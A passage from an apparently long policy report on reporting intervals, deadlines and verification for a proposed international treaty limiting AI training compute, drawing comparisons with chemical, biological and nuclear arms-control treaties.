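The November 2025 paper keeps nearly all of these numbers but changes who makes decisions and who sees the data. It replaces the first draft's 15-member council, which oversees the inspectorate, with one that starts with only the United States and China, each with a veto.

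Before a run above 10²² FLOP can start, inspectors from both countries must be at the site and approve it in writing. Silence no longer counts as approval. The paper sets no deadline for the inspectors, so either country could block a rival's lawful run by doing nothing. Transfers now need approval too, whereas the first draft required only notice and a chance to observe.

The two versions differ most on confidentiality. In the first, the inspectorate keeps information about declared training runs to itself unless it finds a violation, while in the second it passes everything it receives to the United States and China. The rival government's lag therefore falls from indefinite to almost nothing, although the 90-day interval stays the same. Scher and colleagues argue that neither country would rely on an assessment it had not made itself, and they accept the resulting risk of leaks.

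The first draft requires a majority of the council to approve an inspection of a suspected site, while the paper requires consensus. Under the paper, the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory, and the 24-hour deadline for access would then never start. A drafter who copies the deadline should also check who can block an inspection.

Scher and colleagues suggest two gentler ways to begin. One is to stagger the first declaration, so that countries declare data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. The other is for the two countries to start by exchanging confidential lists of their most consequential AI systems once a year, along with the hardware and the locations and capacities of the data centres. Annual lists would be far too slow to catch a violation, but this early stage would come before any limits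 applied.

### Domestic reporting rules

A government can't report what its companies haven't told it, so domestic deadlines affect what a treaty can require. The closest domestic model for a compute declaration is a rule the US Commerce Department proposed in September 2024. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), companies would have reported every quarter on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and on clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, including their plans for the next six months.

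That speed equals the peak speed of about 101,000 H100-equivalents. At 40 percent utilisation, a cluster at the threshold would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. The six-month outlook would have given the government early warning of most runs, but a company could have planned and finished one between two quarterly reports. Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future* traces the proposal to President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes that the order has since been repealed, so the instruction that led to the proposal is no longer in force.

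The Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, now defunct, also set timetables for chips. The text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) required 25 days' notice before certain chip exports to countries under arms embargoes. Exporters that used one of its exemptions to send chips to factories and warehouses abroad had to record the chips entering and leaving each facility and update that record at least every six months.

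| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department proposal (2024) | Models above 10²⁶ operations and very large clusters | Quarterly, with plans for six months | The executive order behind it is gone |
| EU AI Act | A general-purpose model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, or its developer learns that it will | Two weeks | Has applied since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Has applied since January 2026 |
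| New York's AI safety law | A serious safety incident | 72 hours | Large developers must register by 1 January 2027 |

Of the rules in the table that are in force, only the EU's depends on the size of a training run. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, which may be before training begins. But a developer that decides to cross the threshold only as training starts could reach it in three days on 100,000 chips and notify the Commission 11 days later.

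AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law with newer laws in New York and Illinois, and finds that all three focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026) gives the New York deadlines. These laws don't produce a count of chips, but they show that legislators expect large developers to be able to report within days.

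Federal proposals in 2026 have also mostly concerned models. A House bill would make developers report dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). A plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation would require companies to tell the government how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026). Neither looks close to becoming law. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, while AI executives signed a voluntary accord with President Trump (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The administration also has a framework for reviewing new models, but had not published the text as of October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

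In November, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued a rule to stop foreign users from getting around export controls by renting advanced American chips in third countries. A treaty's usage reports would have to name customers who rent chips this way for the same reason.

### An imaginary treaty between two states

The schedule below illustrates how the calculations fit together. Its numbers depend on invented facts about two imaginary countries, State A and State B. In this section, "chips" means H100-equivalents.

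The treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and counts the operations from any earlier run that the developer builds on toward that limit. Each state has one million chips, split between five data centres of 100,000 and 25 of 20,000. A small international inspectorate needs seven days to check a suspicious report, and the two governments need another seven to respond.

The largest hidden cluster in the example has 10,000 chips. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably find data centres down to about that size. They are unsure whether the services could find sites of 1,000 chips, and they expect sites with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. As in the earlier calculations, the example uses 90 days for installing diverted chips.

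| Cluster | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation, 16-bit | Cautious estimate (50%, 8-bit) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips, hidden | 292 days | 117 days |
| 20,000 chips | 146 days | 58 days |
| 40,000 chips | 73 days | 29 days |
| 100,000 chips | 29 days | 12 days |

The drafters must also choose which sites report individually. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of verification methods, describes an approach based on the amount of compute above which a violation becomes possible. A treaty can express this threshold in total operations or in operations per second. A site with 1,000 chips would need eight years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, or a little over three on the cautious estimate. In the example, only sites with more than 1,000 chips report individually, and the rest are included in the national total.

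**Illustrative schedule**

| Item | Interval | Inspectorate reads it | Other state reads it | Public reads it | Advance notice | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holdings | 90 days | After 15 days | National total after 15 days, regions and rough sizes of sites after 90 | National total after 90 days | None | To find diverted chips before a hidden run ends |
| Transfers | Each one above the threshold | Confirmation within 5 days of arrival | After 90 days | Never | 14 days before departure | To let inspectors watch the loading |
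| New sites | Each one | Within 14 days of the decision to build, a power contract or groundworks, whichever is first | Region and planned size after 90 days | Region, once the site opens | At least 90 days before the chips start work | To agree on monitoring in time |
| Total usage | 7 days, or continuous above 40,000 chips | After 3 days, or 1 day above 40,000 chips | National total each quarter, after 90 days | National total each year, after 180 days | None | To find a run that nobody declared |
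| Large runs, above 10²⁵ FLOP | Each one | On notice | 90 days after the run ends | Never | 14 days before the start | To allow an objection before training begins |

Publishing the total after a three-month delay gives away little, because a rival can already extrapolate it fairly well. The other state gets site details later than the inspectorate, and never gets exact addresses. If the inspectorate opens a formal inquiry into a site, the other state can read that site's data at once.

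The transfer threshold is 1,000 chips at one site or 5,000 across the country, counted from the last holdings report. New sites include existing buildings that an operator converts for AI chips. The inspectorate has 60 days from receiving the plans to approve the monitoring.

A developer that expects a training run to pass 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the inspectorate 14 days before training begins. If the inspectorate doesn't respond within 14 days, the run is approved, though the inspectorate may extend that period once, by another 14 days. If a smaller run grows unexpectedly, the developer must stop before it reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, give notice and wait for approval. The threshold is a tenth of the limit, which leaves room for error without requiring notice of every experiment.

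Operators deposit a commitment to each day's usage record within 24 hours. At first, the totals have to come from the operators' own logs. For later reporting, Ansari suggests using counters already built into chips where companies are cooperative. For international verification, Ansari suggests a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, which would track the operations going through each AI chip.

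The first declarations follow the staggered model, but with shorter deadlines. States must declare sites with more than 10,000 chips within 10 days of the treaty taking effect, and the rest within 40. Under MIRI's 120-day deadline, a data centre with 100,000 chips could complete four runs of 10²⁶ FLOP before anyone had to declare it. Even in 10 days it could complete a third of a run, or 85 percent of one on the cautious estimate, so the ban on large runs and the right to inspect should apply from the first day.

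Each state's 30 data centres would send 1,560 weekly usage reports a year, or 3,120 for the two states. That is a lot for people to read, so the reports need a common machine-readable format. They also need stricter tests. At a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the IAEA's usual ceiling, the inspectorate would have 156 false alarms to investigate each year, while at one in a thousand it would have about three. None of the domestic rules above would supply weekly usage data, so both states would have to pass new laws before the treaty took effect.

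### The oldest data and the runs that could finish

The table gives the maximum age of the data in days.

| Data | Inspectorate | Other state | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| National total of chips | 105 | 105 | 180 |
| Site details | 105 | 180 | Never published |
| Usage at sites of 20,000 chips | 10 | 180, national total only | 545, national total only |
| Usage at sites of 100,000 chips | 1 | 180, national total only | 545, national total only |

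Suppose State A secretly starts a prohibited run on one of its 20,000-chip sites just after a reference date. The inspectorate reads the first data by day 10 and finishes checking it by day 17, and the governments act by day 24. The run needs at least 58 days, so they can stop it at least 34 days before it would finish. Weekly reports are still fast enough for sites of up to 40,000 chips, where a run would take 29 days on the cautious estimate, five days longer than the governments need to act.

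Reports and inspections are too slow for a site with 100,000 chips. On the cautious estimate, the run ends on day 12, while inspectors are still checking the first report. The schedule therefore uses continuous monitoring at these sites, along with a provisional pause. Monitoring raises an alarm within a day, the inspectorate has a day to decide whether to ask for a pause, and the operator has a day to comply. By then the run is 10 percent complete, or 26 percent on the cautious estimate. The job stays paused for up to 14 days while inspectors check it. The operator could lose up to 1.4 million chip-days to a false alarm, so the treaty should provide for compensation.

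A one-day alarm is ambitious but may be realistic. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests a method for recognising hidden training from a data centre's power use. The method can run continuously without accumulating false alarms, and over a long run it catches most disguised training within a day. The most effective disguise the researchers found still escaped detection after a day about one time in seven, but it needed 93 percent more compute to produce an equally good model. That would lengthen a 12-day run to about 23 days, so it would finish only a day before weekly reports could stop it. These results are more encouraging than Scher and Thiergart's view in 2024 that power data would reveal little about a well-resourced violator, though a government might find a better disguise than the researchers did.

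Power data are less useful during a lawful run, because inspectors already expect the site to be training. A developer could declare a run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and let it continue past that total. If the inspectorate relied on weekly totals, 100,000 chips could add 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations before anyone read the figures. The schedule should therefore require developers to stop at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wait for the inspectorate to confirm the total.

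To catch a slow run, the inspectorate also has to add up unexplained chip-days at each site over at least 12 months. An operator using 8 percent of a 100,000-chip site could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a year at 40 percent utilisation.

The worst case is longer for diverted chips. If State A moves 10,000 chips to a hidden site just after a holdings reference date, the inspectorate reads the next report on day 105 and the governments act by day 119. Installation and training together take at least 207 days, so a quarterly report is frequent enough. State A could divert just under 5,000 chips without breaking the notice rule for transfers, but training the model on them would take at least 234 days after installation.

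The schedule would not reveal 10,000 chips that State A had hidden before the treaty took effect. State A could use them to finish a prohibited run in 117 to 292 days, so the treaty's first year would be the most dangerous.

### If the clusters were ten times larger

Now suppose each state's largest data centre has a million chips instead of 100,000, and the largest plausible hidden cluster has 100,000 instead of 10,000. This is more realistic, since Colossus 2 already has about 1.5 million chips.

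| | Largest site 100,000 chips | Largest site 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| Cautious estimate | 12 days | 28 hours |
| Progress of the run when the pause takes effect on day 3 | 10 to 26 percent | Finished |
| Main safeguard | Monitoring and a pause | Limits on what the site can do |
| Longest interval for holdings | 90 days | 60 days |

The provisional pause now comes too late. Advance notice doesn't help either, because a violator won't give it. The treaty therefore has to make a prohibited run physically difficult to start. One way is to let the inspectorate switch chips off remotely, an option that Scher and colleagues include for their US-Chinese council. Governments would worry about giving a foreign body that power over their largest data centres, and about someone stealing it.

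A less drastic option is to divide the site into 25 blocks of 40,000 chips, joined by slow links of the kind Scher and Thiergart suggested. A run at the limit would again take at least 29 days on a block, so weekly reports would again be frequent enough. But at 40 percent utilisation, a lawful run just under the limit would take 73 days on one block instead of three days on the whole site. Many commercial runs already last that long, so some developers might accept the delay. The weakness is that methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo need less data between sites, so the permitted speed of the links would have to fall as these methods improved.

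Holdings reports need a smaller change, from a quarterly to a 60-day interval. On the cautious estimate, a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips could finish 102 days after the diversion. The governments could act by day 89 with 60-day reports, but only by day 119 with quarterly ones. Satellites could also spot a hidden site that large more easily. The rules for transfers and new sites can stay as they are, because larger clusters don't shorten the time it takes to move chips or put up a building.

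### A review clause

MIRI's draft and the November paper both provide for a review conference every three years, and Scher and colleagues admit that this may be too long. If the largest data centre kept doubling in capacity every seven months, it would grow 35-fold between conferences, and a run that took 29 days at the first conference would take 20 hours by the next. MIRI's draft lets the head of the inspectorate change the FLOP thresholds and the minimum cluster size immediately, for up to 30 days, after which the council must approve the change. These emergency powers don't explicitly cover reporting intervals, so a state that disliked a shorter interval could argue that the change needed a formal amendment, which every party would have to accept.

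The illustrative treaty avoids that argument by putting a formula in its main text:

1. Every six months, the inspectorate calculates how long a run at the FLOP limit would take on each declared site and on the largest plausible hidden cluster. It uses the fastest credible speed and utilisation and gives both states its working.
2. For usage reports, the interval, lag, checking time and response time, plus five days, must not exceed the completion time at that site. For holdings reports, the same total must not exceed the hidden cluster's installation and completion times together.
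3. If a report fails this test, its interval falls to the longest that passes, starting 30 days after the inspectorate tells both states.
4. If no interval of at least one day passes, the site comes under continuous monitoring. If monitoring and a pause would also be too slow, the operator must divide the site or switch off enough chips to pass the test.
5. Either state may ask for a new calculation when a site grows by a quarter or the parties lower the FLOP limit.
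6. Only the two states together may lengthen an interval, and neither may suspend the schedule on its own.

Suppose algorithms improve threefold a year and the parties lower the limit every six months to match. At the start, a 20,000-chip site needs 58 days for a run at the limit, on the cautious estimate, and the weekly schedule needs 29 days, including the margin. After six months the run takes 34 days, and the weekly schedule is still fast enough. After a year the run takes 19 days, and no reporting interval is short enough, because the lag, checking, response and margin alone add up to 22 days. All 25 smaller sites in each state would then need continuous monitoring.

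The two states could avoid that expense by speeding up checking and response. If each took four days instead of seven, a three-day interval would be short enough. The formula therefore gives both governments a reason to improve the inspectorate's procedures before the reports become too slow, and they can use the six-monthly calculation to estimate roughly how long they have. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, the weekly schedule would fail at the first review.

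The clause makes shortening the reporting interval automatic and lengthening it difficult because an interval that is too long is the more serious mistake. One that is too short wastes effort and exposes somewhat more data until the states agree to relax it, but if it is too long, a prohibited run may finish before the next review. A state might still object to a formula that tightens its obligations without a new vote. The 30-day delay gives it time to challenge the inspectorate's arithmetic, but the shorter interval should take effect on schedule while the challenge continues.

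## Late, missing and misleading reports

States miss reporting deadlines under every treaty that sets them, mostly for ordinary reasons such as a shortage of staff. Occasionally a state stops reporting altogether, or changes its activities around the reference date so that its figures look compliant. A compute inspectorate would have to tell these cases apart within days, because a state violating the treaty can give the same excuses as one that is short of staff.

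### How often states report late

An on-time rate calculated soon after a deadline is too high, because it leaves out states that haven't filed yet. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, declarations on the past year are due by 31 March. For 2024, 69 states with something to declare met the deadline. That was 83 percent of those that had filed by the end of May, according to the OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025). Seven more states filed later, which brought the total to 90 in the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) and lowered the on-time share to 77 percent. The share for 2023 was also 77 percent when the OPCW (2025) counted at the end of 2024.

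Of the 21 states that filed late, five did so within five days of the deadline. The median delay was 35 days, and Kuwait filed 364 days late.

Biological weapons reports arrive later still. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no inspectorate, and its annual reports are confidence-building measures that nobody uses to judge compliance. The United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025) records the head of the convention's small support unit saying that 67 states had met the April deadline, up from 39 in 2020. By 12 September, 108 of the 189 parties had reported, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025).

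States don't always report more punctually with practice. The Arms Trade Treaty requires annual reports on weapons imports and exports. By the parties' first conference after each deadline, 72 percent of the reports for 2015 had arrived, but only 61 percent of those for 2025 (Nijs 2026, *Status of Reporting*).

| Report | Deadline | On time | Received by a later date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons, activity in 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 69 of 90 (77%) | 90 by March 2026 |
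| Chemical weapons, Schedule 2 and 3 plans for 2026 | 1 November 2025 | 35 of 37 (95%) | 37 by March 2026 |
| Biological weapons, activity in 2024 | 15 April 2025 | 67 of 189 (35%) | 108 by September 2025 |
| Arms trade in 2025 | 31 May 2026 | 41% | 70 of 115 (61%) by August 2026 |

The 95 percent in the second row is probably the best guide to how states with many chips would report. The states in that row have chemical plants to declare, so they usually have an office that deals with them. The United States, China, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which matter most for making or using AI chips, met the March deadline in both 2025 and 2026. Ireland and Singapore, which host many data centres, missed it in both years, though in 2026 they warned the OPCW beforehand.

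Even a 95 percent on-time rate would cause trouble with more frequent reports. If each report independently had that chance of being on time, a state would have a 54 percent chance of getting through a year of monthly reports without a late one, and only a 7 percent chance with weekly reports. Real delays are less random than this, and a weekly report soon becomes routine. The length of the delays matters too. In the imaginary treaty, governments could stop a run at a 40,000-chip site with five days to spare. Sixteen of the 21 late chemical declarations would have used up that margin.

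### States with small administrations

The BWC support unit surveyed about 60 national officials at a workshop in 2024. A third spent more than two weeks on their country's annual report, and 42 percent had done the job for only one or two years. Many countries told the unit that their officials had no legal power to demand information from other ministries. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019) describes similar problems in nuclear safeguards. Some states had never set up the accounting systems their agreements require, and some national authorities lacked the legal powers, staff or independence from plant operators to do the work.

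A government office that needs two weeks to write a report can't write one every week. The data centre's operator should therefore send weekly usage reports straight to the inspectorate, with a copy to the government. Officials would not have to compile these reports, but the government would still be responsible for any that were missing.

States with hardly any chips could have lighter duties, as states with hardly any nuclear material do under the IAEA's *small quantities protocols*. The original 1974 version suspended most safeguards procedures. In 2005 the IAEA's board decided this went too far. The revised version requires a first inventory report, allows special inspections, and is not open to a state that has or plans a nuclear facility. For 2024, the IAEA declined to draw any conclusion about 15 states still using the original text, according to figures from the JAEA, Japan's atomic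 energy agency. A compute treaty could excuse states with few chips from regular usage reports, provided they made a first declaration, accepted inspections and lost the exemption as soon as anyone planned a large data centre there.

Training also helps. Since 2022 the BWC support unit has trained officials from 145 states. The number of states that have never reported fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025, and nine countries reported for the first time in 2025. The unit can't prove that its courses caused the fall.

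### Figures arranged for the reporting date

A report can be on time and accurate and still mislead, if the reporter changed its behaviour for the day of the count. Banks are the best-studied example. Regulators compare a bank's capital with its total assets, so a bank looks safer if it shrinks its assets just before the reporting date. In the repo market, dealers borrow cash against securities, often overnight, so a bank can shrink its assets cheaply by not renewing some of these loans for a day or two.

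*Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets* (Munyan, 2015) uses confidential daily records of a large part of the American repo market to compare borrowing at quarter-end with borrowing on the surrounding days. Dealers owned by non-American banks withdrew an average of $170 billion at each quarter-end, about 10 percent of that market, and returned afterwards. Many of those banks reported their leverage as it stood on the last day of the quarter. American banks, which had to use daily averages, showed no comparable drop. The two groups differ in other ways, but it is hard to think of a reason other than the reporting rule for borrowing to fall on exactly those days.

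Lehman Brothers did something similar before it collapsed in 2008. A court-appointed bankruptcy examiner found that Lehman had temporarily moved about $50 billion off its balance sheet at the end of its second quarter. It reported net leverage of 12.1 instead of 13.9.

An operator with 100,000 chips could understate its total by moving 20,000 of them out of sight around the reference date. An average over the reporting period is harder to manipulate this way, because the operator would have to keep the chips hidden for most of the period.

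| Days out of sight | Count on the reference date | Average over 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80,000 | 99,778 |
| 3 | 80,000 | 99,333 |
| 30 | 80,000 | 93,333 |
| 90 | 80,000 | 80,000 |

A running total of usage would also include a prohibited run that the operator pauses on the reference date. The operator would show no training that day, but a 29-day run on 10,000 chips would still add about 290,000 chip-days to the quarter's total.

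Averages have the opposite weakness, because they dilute short bursts of activity. If a site normally uses 5 percent of its chips for training and then uses all of them for three days, its average for the quarter rises only to about 8 percent. A usage report should therefore give the highest daily figure as well as the total. Both figures depend on daily records that the operator could falsify, so inspectors would still need to open some of the committed records at random.

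### New START without data

In February 2023 President Putin announced that Russia was suspending New START. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, he said Russia would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine, and that future talks must include France and Britain. Russia stopped sending data, notifications and telemetry. The United States called this non-compliance and withheld its own information in response. The pandemic had already halted on-site inspections in March 2020, and they never resumed.

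The last full set of Russian data was for 1 September 2022. Those figures were 1,253 days old when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Under the treaty's normal schedule, the latest figures would never have been more than 214 days old.

The United States still had satellites and other intelligence. The State Department continued to judge that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale, but it was less sure about small excesses. Its 2024 report judged that Russia had probably stayed just under the warhead limit for long periods and might at times have gone slightly over it. Russia had its own satellites, and the United States also published its totals for March 2023 without waiting for Russia to do the same. Each government therefore kept a fair idea of how many launchers the other had, but gradually lost confidence about how many warheads were on them.

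That uncertainty matters more now that the limits have expired. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the two arsenals could nearly double if both countries loaded as many warheads as their missiles and bombers can carry, although it thinks this highly unlikely. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Washington never formally answered Russia's offer to observe the limits for another year. Russia's foreign minister said afterwards that his country would respect the limits for as long as the United States did, but neither side has to supply data to support such a promise.

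Satellites would be an even poorer substitute for reports on compute, because a prohibited run can finish in three days, while adding warheads across a submarine fleet takes months.

If one state suspends reporting, a compute treaty could let the injured party stop sending data to the rival government while requiring it to keep reporting to a neutral inspectorate. Withholding data in return is tempting because it requires no sacrifice and denies the other side a benefit, but withholding it from the inspectorate too would deprive inspectors of information about the party that was still complying. Continued reporting would also preserve the records in case the suspending state came back. This arrangement would not have brought Russia back, because Russia's stated reasons had nothing to do with the reporting rules.

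### Overdue verification in Iran

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. In early July, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, and the agency withdrew its inspectors. They returned in August, but not to the bombed sites.

The inspectors could not check the most important item, Iran's estimated 441 kg of highly enriched uranium. The one-month goal had passed, so the IAEA (2025) described its own verification of the declared stock as "overdue". Separately, Iran owed the agency a report on the damaged plants and the material in them. In September the two sides agreed on procedures in Cairo, and Iran then let inspectors into almost all the undamaged facilities. But in November the agency's head told its board that the report had still not arrived (IAEA, 2025).

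A simple compliance score would have made this look like good progress, because inspectors were visiting most of the sites on their list. An inspectorate for compute should weight each site in its score by how much computing the site could do. If a country reports on 29 small data centres but withholds data on one with 100,000 chips, its reporting rate is 97 percent, yet the missing site can finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a month.

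In its June 2026 report, the IAEA still relied on its estimate for June 2025, which was about a year old, against a goal of one month. Reuters reported that inspectors were still waiting in November 2026 to see the new plant at Isfahan. Iran's refusal to apply the modified Code 3.1 makes it harder for them to learn of any other new plants.

Inspectors can still measure missing uranium once they find it, but they could not recover lost usage data through a later inspection. If a 100,000-chip site stopped reporting for 90 days and its logs disappeared, the chips could have completed three runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. The inspectorate would have to assume the worst until the operator produced records that matched its earlier commitments.

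### A response procedure

Escalation at the IAEA is slow. In November 2024 its board asked for a full assessment by spring of possible undeclared nuclear material in Iran, according to the resulting IAEA report of May 2025. The board found Iran in breach on 12 June. Those steps took nearly seven months, long enough for 100,000 chips to complete seven runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

A compute treaty should set the steps for handling an overdue report in advance and time them from the missed deadline. The times below fit the imaginary treaty between State A and State B.

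| Step | Missing holdings report | Missing weekly usage report | Silent monitor at a site above 40,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Day 1 | Same day | At once |
| Request for clarification | Day 7 | Day 1 | Within 6 hours |
| Special inspection | Day 21 | Day 3 | Day 3, after a pause on day 2 |
| Referral to both governments | Day 30 | Day 7 | At once, if the operator refuses to pause |

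A *reminder* can be automatic. The OPCW sends one to every state in January, two and a half months before its main deadline, at almost no cost.

A *request for clarification* asks the state to explain a gap or a discrepancy. In 2025 the OPCW contacted eight states that had declared activities the year before and then sent nothing. It had to ask because the convention, unlike the IAEA's guidelines, does not require a report from a state with nothing to declare. The reply needs a deadline, and even the five days in MIRI's draft would be too long for usage data.

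A *special inspection* goes beyond the routine visits, to any place that could explain the problem. Without one, an accusation can remain unresolved for years. In February 2026, American officials said that China had secretly tested a nuclear weapon in June 2020. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026) reports that the test-ban treaty's monitoring organisation had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, but its head said that the data alone could not establish the cause. The treaty allows on-site inspections to settle such disputes, but only once it enters into force.

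*Referral* hands the matter to the governments, which can press the state, impose penalties or suspend their own obligations. The inspectorate's staff should be able to take the earlier steps without a vote, so that a party can't block an inquiry into itself.

If a weekly report is missing, the inspectorate would refer the case seven days after the deadline. It would have the same seven days to check a suspicious report, so a violator would gain nothing by sending no report instead of a false one. A state that expects to be late should say so early, as the OPCW asks, and might then avoid a penalty. But the warning should not delay the referral, because a violator could also send a warning.

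### Telling an error from concealment

Honest mistakes tend to go in both directions. If a state is as likely to overstate its chips as to understate them, eight corrections in a row would all add chips by chance only once in 256 times. The pattern can have an innocent cause, such as a warehouse that always records deliveries late, but the state should be able to show this. A correction that arrives before anyone asks is also more reassuring than one that covers exactly what inspectors have just found.

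Syria shows how long corrections can go on. It declared its chemical weapons in 2013 and amended the declaration at least 17 times as inspectors raised questions. The truth began to emerge only after its government fell in December 2024. Inspectors collected roughly 6,000 documents from the sites they visited in 2025, and the OPCW (2026) reported that Syria might have needed to declare at least two of those sites. The AP reported that in July 2026 the organisation's council approved plans to destroy part of a recently declared stockpile and Syria regained its voting rights.

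Inspectors can use a site's power draw as an independent check on its declared chip count. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI imply about 1.1 kilowatts of data-centre capacity for each H100-equivalent. A site that declares 20,000 H100-equivalents should therefore need about 22 megawatts, and one that draws 33 megawatts has enough power for another 10,000. Newer chips do more work per watt, and cooling needs vary, so inspectors would have to know the chip types and how the building is cooled before drawing that conclusion.

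Sales figures are more useful for finding large gaps in a state's report than small ones. Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's H100 and H200 sales in late 2024 could be wrong by about 16 percent in either direction. An estimate that rough would not expose 10,000 missing chips in a country with a million, but it might expose 300,000. The inspectorate would need suppliers' delivery records to find the smaller number.

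A single mismatch is weak evidence of deliberate misreporting. Suppose that one discrepancy in 100 is deliberate, and that a power check flags 90 percent of the deliberate ones and 5 percent of the honest ones. Only 15 percent of the flagged cases would then be deliberate. If a second check with the same accuracy also flags a case, the figure rises to 77 percent, provided the two checks are independent. An operator that falsifies its usage logs may also control the power meter, but the grid company and the chip supplier keep their own records.

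### What false alarms cost

In 2018 the IAEA's inspectors made about 3,000 visits of all kinds, which took an average of four and a half days each in the field, including travel and rest. If each of the 156 false alarms a year in the imaginary treaty needed a visit of that length, the visits would take about 700 days of fieldwork. A false alarm rate of one in a thousand would reduce this to three visits, which would take about two weeks.

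Pausing a site costs the operator far more. If renting an H100-equivalent costs $2 an hour, a 14-day pause on 100,000 chips costs about $67 million. Even a 1 percent chance that the run was prohibited would justify the pause if stopping such a run could prevent $7 billion of harm. But the operator and its government would bear the cost while everyone shared the benefit, so without compensation they would soon resist every request to pause.

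False alarms also weaken later warnings, because a government that has seen many come to nothing may be slow to confront a rival over the next one. The inspectorate should therefore keep its early questions routine and confidential, and use the word "violation" only for cases that remain suspect after an inspection.

### Whether frequent reports swamp the analysts

A sceptic might say that nobody will read thousands of reports a year, so frequent reporting gives only an appearance of control. The BWC offers some support for this. In the support unit's survey, 59 percent of officials never or hardly ever looked at other countries' reports, and only 7 percent did so regularly. Shearer, Potter and colleagues also found a lack of analysis in *BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, and doubts about whether the reports were complete and accurate.

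But those reports are annual, and there are only about 110 of them. They go unread largely because no one is assigned to read them. Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notifications in the 12 years before the suspension, or about six a day, and both had permanent staff to handle them. The imaginary treaty's weekly reports would average between eight and nine a day. Software could check each report against the previous one and pass on only the exceptions.

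The objection is stronger when applied to funding. By 2018 the IAEA had more material and facilities to monitor than in earlier years, but its budget had not kept pace. If a compute treaty automatically shortens its reporting intervals as training gets faster, it should increase the inspectorate's funding by the same rule. Otherwise the extra reports will only lengthen the queue, adding to the checking time that the shorter interval was meant to offset.

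Shorter reports would also help. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) says that simpler BWC forms might bring in more reports but make each one less useful. Compute reports can avoid much of this problem because inspectors need only a few facts each week. Each week, an operator could send its total operations, highest daily figure and number of chips in use, and provide details of individual jobs only for the days that inspectors choose to check.
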